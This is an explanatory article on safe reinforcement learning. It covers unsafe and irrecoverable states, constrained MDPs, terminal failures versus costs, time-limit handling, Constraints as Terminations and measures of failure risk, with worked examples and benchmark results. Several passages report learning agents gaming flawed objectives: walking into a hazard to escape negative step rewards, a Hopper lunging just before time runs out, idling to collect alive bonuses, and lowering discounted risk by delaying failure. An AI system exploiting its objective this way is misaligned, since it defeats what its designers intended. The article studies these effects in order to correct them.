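# Reinforcement Learning with Unsafe States: Terminal Failures, Cost Constraints and Measures of Risk

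## Unsafe states in a decision process

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also avoid certain states, such as a robot falling over, a car touching a pedestrian, or a reactor exceeding its pressure limit. The designer can usually list these states in advance. Keeping the agent out of them is harder because it starts without information about what its actions do, and because the most rewarding sequence of actions often passes close to unsafe states.

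### States, actions and returns

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy, written π, is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks an action in each state.

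In an example grid of two rows and three columns, the agent starts in the bottom left cell, the goal is at the bottom right, and a hazard lies between them. Entering the goal earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. Entering either the goal or the hazard ends the episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. The safe route goes up, right, right and down.

The return is the sum of rewards over the episode, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later ones:

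R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9 the safe route earns its only reward on the fourth move, so its return is 0.9³ = 0.729. The value of a state, V^π(s), is the expected return from state s onwards under policy π. For an agent on the safe route, the cell above the goal has a value of 1, the top middle cell 0.9 and the top left cell 0.81. The action value, Q^π(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and follows π after that:

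Q^π(s, a) = E[r₀ + γV^π(s₁)]

Here E is the average over random outcomes, and s₁ is the state the agent lands in. In the top middle cell, moving right has an action value of 0.9, moving left has 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, and moving down into the hazard has 0. Q-learning estimates these values from experience and favours the action with the highest estimate.

If the floor of the top middle cell is slippery, so that one attempt in ten to move right drops the agent into the hazard, the action value of moving right falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The top left cell had the same value on the dry floor, where the agent was three moves from the goal and in no danger. A designer who looks only at values therefore cannot distinguish a one in ten chance of falling into the hazard from a slightly longer walk.

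### States that are lost before anything happens

An unsafe state is one that the designer wants the agent never to enter. The environment can mark it by ending the episode, which makes it a terminal failure, or by assigning a cost and letting the episode continue. In both cases, the agent must also avoid any state from which it cannot avoid reaching an unsafe one.

A car is driving toward an obstacle on a straight road divided into cells. It moves 3 cells per step, and before each move the driver can lower the speed by 1. Under full braking the car moves 2 cells, then 1, then none, so it needs 3 free cells to stop. If it has only 2, a collision is already unavoidable, because the first move uses up both cells and the next one hits the obstacle.

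*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls such a state irrecoverable: it is not itself a safety violation, but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. A state is safe if some sequence of actions from it avoids violations forever. The paper counts both violations and irrecoverable states as unsafe. The narrower usage, in which only the collision is unsafe, has the advantage of separating what an engineer can write down from what someone has to work out. An engineer knows that a collision is bad, but working out which speeds and distances make one inevitable requires knowledge of the car's dynamics, which the agent often has yet to learn.

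The example also shows why the state has to include speed. A car with two free cells ahead is safe at speed 2, where it needs only 1, but doomed at speed 3, where it needs 3. A state that recorded only position would not distinguish between these cars, which would break the Markov assumption. The doomed region also grows quickly with speed, because a car at speed v needs v(v − 1)/2 free cells, which is 45 at speed 10.

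But the crash comes soon. Even at speed 10, a doomed car hits the obstacle within 9 moves, however hard it brakes. Thomas and colleagues assume a similar limit in general, a fixed number of steps within which every irrecoverable state ends in a violation, so an agent with an accurate model of its world needs to look only that far ahead. This seems reasonable for braking and balancing, but less so for failures that develop slowly, such as when a robot has driven too far from its charger and will run out of battery in three hours.

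The definition also assumes that transitions are deterministic. When they are random, as on an icy road, a state can lie anywhere between safe and irrecoverable, and the designer has to consider the probability of failure.

### Why failure needs its own scale

One way to keep an agent out of unsafe states is to add a large negative reward for entering them. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, argued against relying on this penalty alone. Their example is a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure climbs too high. The return is the plant's yield, and they thought it inappropriate to include the harm of an explosion in the same return when human lives are at stake. Somebody would have to decide how many tonnes of product make up for one explosion.

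Geibel and Wysotzki also had a practical reason for treating risk, the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, as a quantity separate from the return. An agent with a large penalty will generally avoid unsafe states, but the designer still does not know how likely it is to enter one. In their approach, the designer sets the highest acceptable risk, and the agent maximizes its return within that limit. They did not aim for the smallest possible risk, since in most processes nobody can rule out failure entirely.

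Their small experiment supports this. In a 6×6 grid with 11 unsafe cells along two edges, each move had a 0.21 chance of not going as intended, and one of the two goals was right next to the unsafe cells. The policy with the lowest risk had an average value of 0.442. The policy that maximised value raised this by less than 0.02, to 0.46, but its risk exceeded the chosen limit of 0.13 from two more cells than the lowest-risk policy's did. Measuring the variance of the return would not have helped, because a policy that headed for the unsafe cells as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed for the goals.

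OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) makes a similar case with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the trips pay well enough, reckless driving is the best policy. A designer who fixes the fine before training finds out only afterwards how many collisions it allowed. The alternative is to fix an acceptable collision rate and let the training algorithm raise the fine until the car complies. (In the mathematics of constrained optimisation, that adjustable fine is a Lagrange multiplier.)

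### The constrained decision process

A constrained MDP (CMDP) writes this idea into the model. It adds to the MDP a cost c(s, a), separate from the reward, and a budget d, the largest amount of cost that the designer allows. The agent's problem becomes:

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] over all policies π, subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Suppose that in the slippery grid, entering the hazard has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and costs are undiscounted. The safe route then has an expected cost of 0.1, which meets a budget of 0.1 but not one of 0.05. An agent can still meet the budget of 0.05 by flipping a coin at the start of each episode and attempting the crossing only on heads, although each attempt still carries a one in ten risk of entering the hazard. Geibel and Wysotzki note that the best policies for constrained problems are in general random and depend on where the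 agent starts.

Papers define the constraint on expected cost differently. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani et al., 2026) requires the expected cost to stay within the budget from every state. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2023) averages over the starting states, so an agent may exceed the budget from some of them if its expected cost from the others is low enough. It also allows several costs, each with its own budget. In all these versions the budget applies to an average over episodes. With d = 25 and no discounting, for example, one episode in ten may have a cost of 250 if the other nine have a cost of zero. Other forms of constraint exist, but *CRAX* describes the limit on expected cost as the most widely adopted.

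One objection to CMDPs is that they only move the difficulty, because a designer who might misspecify the reward can also misspecify the cost. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei respond that people can teach an agent a cost function through examples and preferences, just as they can a reward function. They also conjecture that prohibitions transfer between tasks better than goals do, since "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. This is plausible for broad prohibitions, but it doesn't help with dangers that nobody thought of.

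### Failures in training and failures afterwards

An agent may fail thousands of times during training before it learns a policy that never fails. The untrained agent in the small grid does not know that moving down from the top middle cell is worse than moving right, and it finds out by trying. The usual exploration methods rely on random actions, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) notes that these do not guarantee safety.

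Failures during learning hardly matter in a simulator, but they matter a good deal for a factory robot that learns on the job. In OpenAI's example, such a robot may begin by flailing at random beside the people who work there. Safety in training, which means that the agent does little damage while it learns, is therefore a separate requirement from safety in deployment, which means that the finished policy fails rarely enough. Ray and colleagues measure safety in deployment by the expected cost of the final policy and safety in training by the average cost over the whole of training.

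The final policy can have a low cost even if the agent reached many unsafe states during training. Suppose an agent trains for 10 million steps, collides on 1% of the first million and never collides again. Its final policy has a cost of zero, but it had 10,000 collisions during training. Even a well-chosen fixed penalty can at best ensure that the final policy has zero cost, not that the agent avoids collisions while learning.

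Headline results tend to describe the finished policy. Tomilin and colleagues, for instance, train each agent for 500 million steps and call its policy safe if the average cost over 128 evaluation episodes stays below 25. They report violations during training separately, and those figures are the first to check when judging whether a method is fit for use on a physical robot.

### The test environments

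Many of the measurements in this field come from a few simulated environments, most of which run on the physics simulator MuJoCo. The word "unsafe" means something different in each environment.

| Environment | Task | What counts as unsafe | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island Navigation | Cross a small grid to a goal | Entering water | The episode ends |
| Safety Gym | Reach goals, press buttons or push a box | Running into clutter | A cost |
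| Safety-Gymnasium, navigation | The same tasks, circling and others | Entering hazard zones, hitting obstacles, crossing boundary walls | A cost |
| Safety-Gymnasium, speed limits | Move forward as fast as possible | Exceeding the limit | A cost of 1 per step |
| MuJoCo walkers | Move forward | Falling over | The episode ends |

Island Navigation is an environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) gives its size as 8×6 cells. The agent is a robot that is not waterproof, and at every step it receives its distance to the nearest water. It must reach the goal while keeping that distance above zero, even during learning. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) uses an adapted version in which entering the water brings a negative reward and ends the episode.

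Safety Gym offers three robots (a simple Point, a wheeled Car and a four-legged Doggo), three tasks and two levels of difficulty, which makes 18 combinations. The layout changes at random with each episode so that an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. By default, the cost is either 0 or 1. Ji and colleagues objected that this loses information, because brushing against a vase receives the same cost as hitting it hard.

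Their successor, Safety-Gymnasium, adds robots and tasks and allows graded costs. In its Goal tasks, according to *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), the cost grows as the robot moves deeper into a hazard zone. Obstacles include solid pillars, fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins. The usual cost budget is 25 per episode. When Ji and colleagues trained the Car robot with PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs, its cost was about 59 on the easier Goal task and 216 on the harder one.

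In the speed-limit tasks, walking, hopping and swimming robots incur a cost of 1 for every step above a speed threshold. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* documentation, the threshold is half the top speed that a PPO agent reached after a million steps of training. The task therefore tests whether an agent can obey a rule that conflicts with its reward, since the threshold does not mark a physical danger. The PPO agent controlling the four-legged Ant had a cost of about 944, far above a budget of 25, which allows speeding on 2.5% of the steps in a 1,000-step episode. Thresholds have also changed between versions, from 2.35 to 1.41 for the Humanoid, so costs from different versions are not comparable.

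The walkers come from Gymnasium, a common library of test environments, and the danger for them is falling. Gymnasium ends a Humanoid episode when the height of the torso leaves the range from 1.0 to 2.0. It ends an episode of the one-legged Hopper when the height drops below 0.7 or the lean exceeds 0.2 radians either way. Thomas and colleagues use these terminal failures, along with a version of the two-legged Cheetah that fails when its head touches the ground. The Humanoid normally receives a reward of 5 for every step it stays upright, so it already learns not to fall. Thomas and colleagues removed such bonuses, so that the reward covers only forward movement and a small penalty for effort, and safety has to come from the method under test.

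## Choosing between ending the episode and charging a cost

A walker's episode ends when it falls, whereas a Safety Gym robot that hits a vase receives a cost and continues. The designer of a new task has to choose between these arrangements. The choice affects what the agent learns and determines whether readers can interpret the cost figures as probabilities.

Ending the episode punishes the agent even if the designer sets no penalty, because the agent earns nothing more. In Geibel and Wysotzki's 6×6 grid, entering an unsafe cell brought a reward of 0, the same as an ordinary move, but it removed any chance of reaching a goal. The loss depends on how much reward the agent could still have earned. A walker that earns 1 per step with γ = 0.99 and could keep walking indefinitely loses a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 when it falls. An agent stuck in a corner where it can't earn any more reward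 loses nothing, so it has no reason to avoid the hazard beside it.

The choice also changes the training data. *DeepMimic* (2018), a method for teaching movement skills to simulated characters, ends the episode when a part such as the torso or head touches the ground. Without this rule, the early data would consist mostly of characters struggling on the floor, and the network would use much of its capacity to model this behaviour. With the rule, however, the characters never practise getting up. The episode should continue if recovery is possible and useful, as it is for a robot that has exceeded a speed limit, but it can end after a failure that allows no recovery, such as an explosion.

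### When expected cost is a probability

Terminal failure has a mathematical advantage. Geibel (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, defined risk as the probability of entering a fatal state and treated it as an undiscounted total alongside the discounted return. Geibel and Wysotzki's Proposition 4.1 justifies this:

ρ^π(s) = E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …], starting from s₀ = s

Here ρ^π(s) is the risk of state s under policy π, and cₜ is the cost at step t.

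The proof needs one addition to the MDP, an extra end state. The agent moves there after reaching any terminal state, whether a goal or a failure, and stays there for ever. The move from an unsafe state to the end state costs 1, and every other move costs 0. If an episode reaches an unsafe state, the agent leaves that state exactly once and never returns, so the costs add up to 1. If an episode never reaches an unsafe state, they add up to 0. The total cost C can therefore take only these two values, and its average is:

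E[C] = 1 × P(C = 1) + 0 × P(C = 0) = P(C = 1)

This is the probability that the episode contains a failure, as claimed in the proposition. Charging the cost when the agent leaves an unsafe state, rather than when it enters, makes the formula correct for an agent that starts in one. Such an agent has a risk of 1, although it never enters the state.

Because risk is now an expected total, an agent can learn it in the same way as it learns values. For an action taken in a non-terminal state, the risk is the average risk of the states that it may lead to:

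ρ^π(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) ρ^π(s′), summed over the next states s′

For the slippery move in the small grid, this gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. A budget of d = 0.1 on this cost limits the chance of failure to 10%.

### Repeated violations and discounted ones

The proof relies on the cost occurring at most once per episode and counting the same whenever it occurs. Suppose that an agent has a 1% chance of a violation at each step, independently of earlier steps, and that an episode has at most 100 steps. If the first violation ends the episode, the probability of failure is:

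1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.634

If the episode continues after a violation, the expected number of violations is 100 × 0.01 = 1.0. The chance of at least one violation is still 0.634, but it can't be worked out from the expected cost alone. Another agent might commit no violations in 99 episodes out of 100 and violate the constraint at every step of the remaining one. Its expected cost is also 1.0, but its chance of at least one violation is only 0.01.

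The expected number of violations per episode is never lower than the probability of having any, because every episode with a violation adds at least 1 to the count. A budget of 0.05 violations per episode therefore guarantees at most a 5% chance of a violation, but the usual budget of 25 in Safety-Gymnasium does not limit that probability.

A designer who cares only whether a violation ever happens can artificially end the episode at the first one. Geibel and Wysotzki did this with a tank that feeds a distillation column. The level and the concentrations had to stay in range throughout the run with a given probability, so only the first violation mattered. When it occurred, they moved the process to the end state and charged a cost of 1, although a real tank would keep running.

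Discounting causes a different error. If the first violation ends the episode and γ = 0.99, the discounted risk in the same example is:

Σ 0.99ᵗ × 0.99ᵗ × 0.01 = 0.435, summed over t = 0 to 99

One factor of 0.99ᵗ is the probability of reaching step t without a violation, and the other is the discount. Discounted risk never exceeds the true risk, and the later the failure comes, the larger the gap between them. An agent that is certain to fail on its 500th step has a discounted risk of 0.99⁴⁹⁹, or about 0.007, so it would meet a budget of 0.01. An agent can also lower its discounted risk by delaying a failure without making it any less likely.

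But discounting the risk makes learning more stable. When the return is discounted and the risk is not, Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm may oscillate, because the best policy for the two combined may not be a fixed, deterministic one. With the same γ for both, the combination is an ordinary reward with a fixed penalty for failure, and the algorithm converges in a finite MDP for any given weighting. They suggested keeping two estimates of the risk, a discounted one for learning and an undiscounted one for checking the limit. In their grid experiment, this produced the same policy as learning with the undiscounted risk. The second estimate takes little computation, and without it a designer can't justify calling the learned figure a probability of failure.

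### A time limit is not a failure

Training episodes also end when time runs out. The MuJoCo walkers have a default limit of 1,000 steps, and a walker still upright at that point has not failed. Problems arise when the learning code uses the same signal for failures and timeouts and handles them alike.

Most of these algorithms bootstrap, which means that they estimate the value of a state from the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, considered tasks that have no natural end but which the designer cuts into short episodes for training. They gave the correct target y for the update as:

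y = r, if the environment itself ended the episode

y = r + γV(s′), otherwise, including when time ran out

Suppose a walker earns 1 per step and never falls, and the discount factor γ is 0.99, so its true value is 100. At the time limit, the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. Code that treats the limit as terminal uses a target of 1, as if the walker had fallen. The walker's observations don't include the time, so the same posture usually has a target of 100 but has a target of 1 when the limit arrives in that posture, and the value estimate settles between the two.

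A learned risk estimate must also treat time limits differently from failures and goals. Its target should be 1 after a failure, 0 after reaching a goal, and ρ(s′) when time runs out. Recording time limits as failures makes the agents that survive longest appear the most dangerous, while recording them as safe endings hides any failure that was about to happen. Gymnasium reports failures and goals as "terminated" and time limits as "truncated", but the training code still has to use the distinction.

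The correction makes a large difference. Pardo and colleagues trained the Hopper in episodes of only 200 steps, and with the corrected target it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports significant improvements, particularly for Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more often.

Some tasks end at a fixed time. Pardo and colleagues argue that the time limit is then part of the environment and the agent should receive the remaining time as an input. This is correct, but it can produce reckless behaviour near the end. When they gave the Hopper agent the remaining time in 300-step episodes, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. The jump gained distance, and the robot would have fallen only after the episode ended. A designer who wants the robot to be upright afterwards should not treat the time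 limit as the end of the task.

### When failing early pays

Ending the episode deters an agent only if it would have earned more by continuing. Many tasks charge −1 per step to encourage speed. Suppose that a hazard is 2 steps away and the goal is 10 steps away, with no discounting and no extra reward for arriving. Walking into the hazard gives a return of −2, and reaching the goal gives −10, so the agent learns to walk into the hazard. With a penalty P for failure, the goal is better only if:

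−10 > −2 − P, which means P > 8

The penalty has to exceed the cost of the steps that the agent saves by failing. If the goal were 50 steps away, a penalty of 8 would no longer be enough and P would have to exceed 48. (The size that a penalty needs in general also depends on chance and discounting.)

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) found this effect when balancing an inverted pendulum. Combining early termination with costs created false optima, in which the controller did well by ending the episode as soon as possible. According to the paper, earlier work had not stressed this danger enough. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) showed that even idealised agents seek termination if their rewards are negative and avoid it if they are positive, so the effect does not come from weak learning algorithms.

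Geibel and Wysotzki's tank control problem has the same structure. The reward is minus the squared distance from the ideal outflow, so it is never above zero, and they set the value after a violation to zero. Violating a limit immediately therefore gives as high a return as controlling the tank perfectly, and only the separate risk term penalizes the violation.

The problem is harder to notice when the agent learns its reward from demonstrations, since the designer may not know whether the learned rewards are positive or negative. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a test for this. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other, so the agent should keep the episode going when rewards are positive and end it immediately when they are negative. An algorithm biased towards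 either choice passes only one version.

A common remedy is an alive bonus, a fixed reward for each step before the episode ends. In the example above, a bonus of 2 turns each step's −1 into +1, so reaching the goal earns 10 and entering the hazard earns 2. But wandering for 100 steps earns 100, so the agent now avoids the goal too, unless the reward for reaching it exceeds the bonuses it gives up. Pardo and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a Hopper agent with undiscounted rewards and no information about the remaining time. It learned to stay in place and collect its bonus.

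### Constraints as Terminations

A walking robot may have dozens of limits on its torques, joint speeds and contact forces, and before training it breaks some of them at almost every step. If every violation ended the episode, the robot would have almost nothing to learn from. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) proposed a compromise called Constraints as Terminations (*CaT*). Each violation reduces all later reward by a fraction that grows with the size of the violation, but the simulation continues.

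Let cᵢ be the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, and let cᵢ⁺ be the same quantity with negative values replaced by zero. At each step the method computes a termination probability:

δ = maxᵢ pᵢᵐᵃˣ × clip(cᵢ⁺ / cᵢᵐᵃˣ, 0, 1)

The scale cᵢᵐᵃˣ is a moving average of the largest violation in each batch of training data, and the clip keeps the ratio between 0 and 1. The designer sets pᵢᵐᵃˣ, the highest termination probability that limit i can produce. The agent then maximises:

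E[Σₜ γᵗ (1 − δ₀)(1 − δ₁)…(1 − δₜ) rₜ]

Suppose that the torque limit is 3 newton metres, the worst recent violation was 1 newton metre, and pᵐᵃˣ = 0.25. A torque of 3.4 newton metres gives δ = 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, which reduces the reward from that step and every later one by 10%. After ten such steps, later rewards count for 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of their original value. Ten steps at 3.04 newton metres would leave them at 90%. In PPO, the method multiplies each reward by 1 − δ and uses δ in place of the usual end-of-episode flag, without drawing a random number to decide whether the episode ends. This takes a few lines of code.

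A hard constraint has pᵐᵃˣ = 1, so a large enough violation removes all later reward. Chane-Sane and colleagues used hard constraints for collisions of the robot's knees or body and for excessive foot forces. They made the other constraints soft, raising pᵐᵃˣ from 0.05 to 0.25 during training so that the robot could explore first and comply later. *LoComposition* (2026), also on four-legged walking, uses soft constraints for actuators and posture and hard constraints for failures, but ends the episode on any violation of a hard constraint.

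The gradual version was necessary for Solo-12, a four-legged robot trained with more than 60 constraint terms. When Chane-Sane and colleagues made every constraint hard, so that any violation removed all later reward, the robot earned no reward and never learned to walk. With a mixture of hard and gradual constraints, it earned a reward of 683 in simulation and exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time. With a rival method that adds constraint penalties to the learning objective, it earned 593 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. On the physical robot, the policies got over stairs, a slope and a high platform in 79% of attempts and again exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. A variant that also treated the speed command as a constraint succeeded in 91% of attempts but exceeded the limit 1.7% of the time.

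These percentages are shares of time. The method's constraint also limits how often the robot is in violation rather than the probability that it ever commits a violation, so Proposition 4.1 does not apply to it.

### What the method optimises

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, identified the problem that such methods solve. Their agent "survives" each step with probability α = exp(−kc), where c is the size of the violation and k sets the severity. Survival is defined only mathematically, so the physical robot may be intact when it ends. They proved that adding a constant b to every reward adds b times the probability of surviving to the objective scaled by 1 − γ. An alive bonus therefore acts as a Lagrange multiplier on survival, and if a fixed bonus already produces enough survival, the designer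 has no multiplier to adjust.

They also explain that a cost budget suits fuel or total exposure, where using less now leaves more for later. It doesn't suit a limit on joint load, because an hour of gentle walking doesn't make it safe for a robot to overload its knee afterwards. Neither formulation can generally replace the other, because the probability of survival can stay the same while the expected total cost grows without limit. On CarButton, a Safety-Gymnasium task with a cost budget, one version of their method either exceeded the budget or lost most of its reward. On a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles, where the limits concerned speed, forces and muscle use, their method reached its most human-like gait after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million for the specialised method. The two gaits were about equally good, with 62.9% and 64.6% of the gait cycle close to human measurements,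 respectively.

### Penalties that shrink

Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, found a flaw in how designers combine Constraints as Terminations with penalties. The factor 1 − δ multiplies the whole reward, including negative terms, so breaking a limit makes a negative total less negative. This is a less obvious form of the problem with negative step rewards. For example, if a step earns 1 for the task and −3 for using too much power, the total is −2. If the robot also breaks a soft limit, the total rises to −1.5 with δ = 0.25, or to 0 with δ = 1. High power use tends to come with high torques, so the power penalty shrinks when the robot is also breaking its torque limit.

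They remedy this by keeping every reward term at or above zero. Instead of subtracting the power use ψ, they add a reward of exp(−ψ/μ), where μ is a scaling constant. This reward is 1 at zero power and falls towards 0 as power rises. A larger δ can then only reduce the return from a given course of action. The argument is algebraic, and their ablations varied the constraints but not the form of the rewards, so it is still unclear how much the flaw matters in practice.

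Chane-Sane and colleagues had assumed non-negative rewards because a designer can add a constant to any reward that has a lower limit. *SoloParkour* (2024), which applied the method to a robot that navigates by vision, added a survival bonus of 0.5 per step and raised any negative total to zero. Milosevic and colleagues' result implies that adding a constant puts extra weight on survival. Raising negative totals to zero gives all those steps the same reward, even if some were worse than others.

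The lunar robot, a four-legged machine with an arm, violated no hard constraints in 5,000 simulated episodes. It exceeded its knee torque limit 0.006% of the time, compared with 13.92% for a policy trained without the soft constraints. But it exceeded its speed limit of 0.25 metres per second 11.58% of the time. Some targets were 2.5 metres away and the episode lasted 10 seconds, so the robot could reach them only by moving at the limit throughout. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues regard this as the intended behaviour of a soft constraint. That is reasonable, but it means a soft constraint does not guarantee that the robot will stay within the limit. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) likewise found that a humanoid trained with this method repeatedly exceeded a joint speed limit for brief periods.

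### Tasks with several phases

The scale cᵢᵐᵃˣ can also weaken a constraint. In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated spacecraft to approach a tumbling piece of debris, grip it between two arms and stop its rotation. They rejected a cost budget because the policy could use its whole allowance of contact force at impact, when one excessive force might break the debris.

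During the grip, the spacecraft's body should drift at no more than 0.01 metres per second. During the approach it moves at about 0.1, and this excess of 0.09 sets the scale against which all violations are measured. A dangerous drift of 0.01 above the limit during the grip therefore gives δ = 0.25 × 0.01/0.09, or about 0.03, which barely discourages it. The solution was to use two constraints, a loose limit of 0.08 that always applies and the tight limit of 0.01 that applies only during contact and has its own scale. With pᵐᵃˣ raised to 0.5 for the tight limit, the same drift gives δ of about 0.5. The resulting policy succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated trials, while a version with the single constraint failed, as predicted.

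### Matching the encoding to the problem

| Problem | Suitable encoding | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| The task cannot continue after a failure, such as a crash | End the episode, with an undiscounted cost of 1 | Probability of failure |
| The process continues, but only the first violation matters | End the episode artificially at the first violation | Probability of any violation |
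| Harm adds up, as with fuel use or exposure | Continue, with a cost per step and a budget | Expected total cost |
| Many operating limits, with recovery possible | Constraints as Terminations, with non-negative rewards | No guaranteed figure, so measure how often and by how much the agent exceeds each limit |
| Time runs out in a task with no natural end | Charge no failure cost and bootstrap from the last state | Value or risk beyond the time limit |

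## Measuring the risk of states near the unsafe region

Ending an episode or assigning a cost marks only the unsafe states. An agent also needs an estimate of how dangerous the surrounding states are, because it can still avoid the unsafe region from there.

A small example shows how the available measures differ. An agent moves along a line of positions numbered 0 to 4, going up or down by one at each step. Position 0 is a failure, position 4 is the goal, and reaching either one ends the episode. The agent moves up with probability 0.9 under a "steady" policy and 0.5 under an "even" policy.

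### The probability of ever failing

Risk in the sense of Geibel and Wysotzki, the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the risk of a state in terms of the risks of the states that may follow it:

ρ^π(s) = 1, if s is unsafe

ρ^π(s) = 0, if s is a goal or another safe ending

ρ^π(s) = Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) ρ^π(s′), summed over actions a and next states s′, otherwise

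For the steady policy this gives three equations:

ρ(1) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × ρ(2)

ρ(2) = 0.1 × ρ(1) + 0.9 × ρ(3)

ρ(3) = 0.1 × ρ(2) + 0.9 × 0

Under the steady policy, the risk of failure is 11.1% from position 1, 1.22% from position 2 and 0.122% from position 3. Under the even policy, the risks are 75%, 50% and 25%. An agent next to the failure under the steady policy is safer than an agent next to the goal under the even policy, so a risk figure means little without the policy it was calculated for.

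The equation assumes that the episode ends at a failure. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a version for processes that continue:

φ^π(s) = max{u(s), E[φ^π(s′)]}

Here u(s) is 1 if the state is unsafe and 0 otherwise. Once the agent is in an unsafe state, the maximum is 1 and later violations cannot raise it. The result is the probability of at least one violation, even in a task where the expected number of violations is 25. (It ignores how bad the violation is, unlike measures based on the worst margin along a path.)

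Without discounting, the Bellman equation for risk can have more than one solution. Suppose an agent steps back and forth between two safe cells, A and B, for ever. The equation requires only that ρ(A) = ρ(B), so 0, 0.5 and 1 all satisfy it, although the true risk is 0. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) gives the standard remedy, which is to start every estimate at zero and apply the equation repeatedly. The estimates then rise to the smallest solution, which is the true risk. The solution is unique if the MDP has no end components, which are sets of states where an agent can stay for ever.

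*Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes a second calculation that starts from 1 and gives an upper bound, so the gap between the two bounds limits the error. If there are end components, the gap may not close unless the designer first merges each one into a single state. These methods are hard to apply to a neural network because its initial outputs are usually random, so a false risk can persist in a loop like the one between A and B. Discounting removes the ambiguity, but the result is no longer the probability of failure.

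### Failing within a fixed number of steps

The risk within m steps, written ρₘ, avoids this ambiguity because the calculation has a fixed end. It starts with ρ₀(s), which is 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for any other. For states where the episode has not ended, each further step of the horizon takes an average:

ρₘ₊₁(s) = Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) ρₘ(s′)

Under the even policy, the risks within one step are 50%, 0% and 0% from positions 1, 2 and 3. Within three steps they are 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%, and they rise towards 75%, 50% and 25% as the horizon grows. An agent at position 3 that looks only two steps ahead finds no risk. The horizon therefore has to be longer than the time the agent needs to get away from the unsafe region.

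Milosevic and colleagues prove that their survival-based method can enforce a limit on this quantity exactly. If any violation reduces survival to zero, the probability of surviving to step t equals the probability of no violation so far.

A short horizon also suits an agent that sees only its surroundings. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that can recognise unsafe states only within a few steps of its position, and they choose m to be no larger than that range. They had to deal with a circularity, since the risk depends on the agent's later actions and the agent chooses those actions partly by their risk. Their solution is to assume that after the action under consideration, the agent always takes the action it believes to be safest:

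ρₘ(s) = min over a of ρₘ(s, a)

This makes the estimate optimistic. If the agent in the example could choose between steady and even movement at every step, the method would use the steady probabilities when the agent was moving evenly.

Mitta and colleagues also account for how little the agent may know. An action that it has tried three times without harm is not as reassuring as one it has tried 300 times. Their agent keeps a probability distribution over the possible transition probabilities and derives an approximate mean and variance for the risk. From these it computes an upper estimate:

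upper estimate = mean + √(variance × C/(1 − C))

If the agent's estimate of the risk has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 1%, and the required confidence C is 0.9, the upper estimate is 1% + 3 × 1% = 4%. The agent can then be at least 90% confident that the true risk is no higher than 4%. The agent uses this figure to rule out actions.

In a small version of Pacman, about 25% of episodes failed whether the horizon was two steps (77 of 311) or three (68 of 275). Mitta and colleagues trained only one agent for each horizon, so this is weak evidence that the extra step made no difference.

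### When failure is certain in the long run

Some tasks have no goal state where the danger ends. If a robot has a 0.1% chance of falling at every step, it will eventually fall wherever it starts. The risk of ever failing is then 100% in every state, so it doesn't distinguish better states from worse ones.

Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, measure how fast the chance of survival declines instead. Let Z(t, s) be the probability that an agent starting in state s has not failed after t steps. For large t:

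Z(t, s) ≈ c × φ(s) × σᵗ

The survival rate σ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes the policy as a whole. The score φ(s) describes how safe a state is relative to the others, and c is a constant. The scores satisfy:

E[φ(s′)] = σφ(s), with φ = 0 after a failure

The average score of the next states is therefore σ times the current state's score. σ is the dominant eigenvalue of this averaging operation, and φ is the corresponding eigenfunction.

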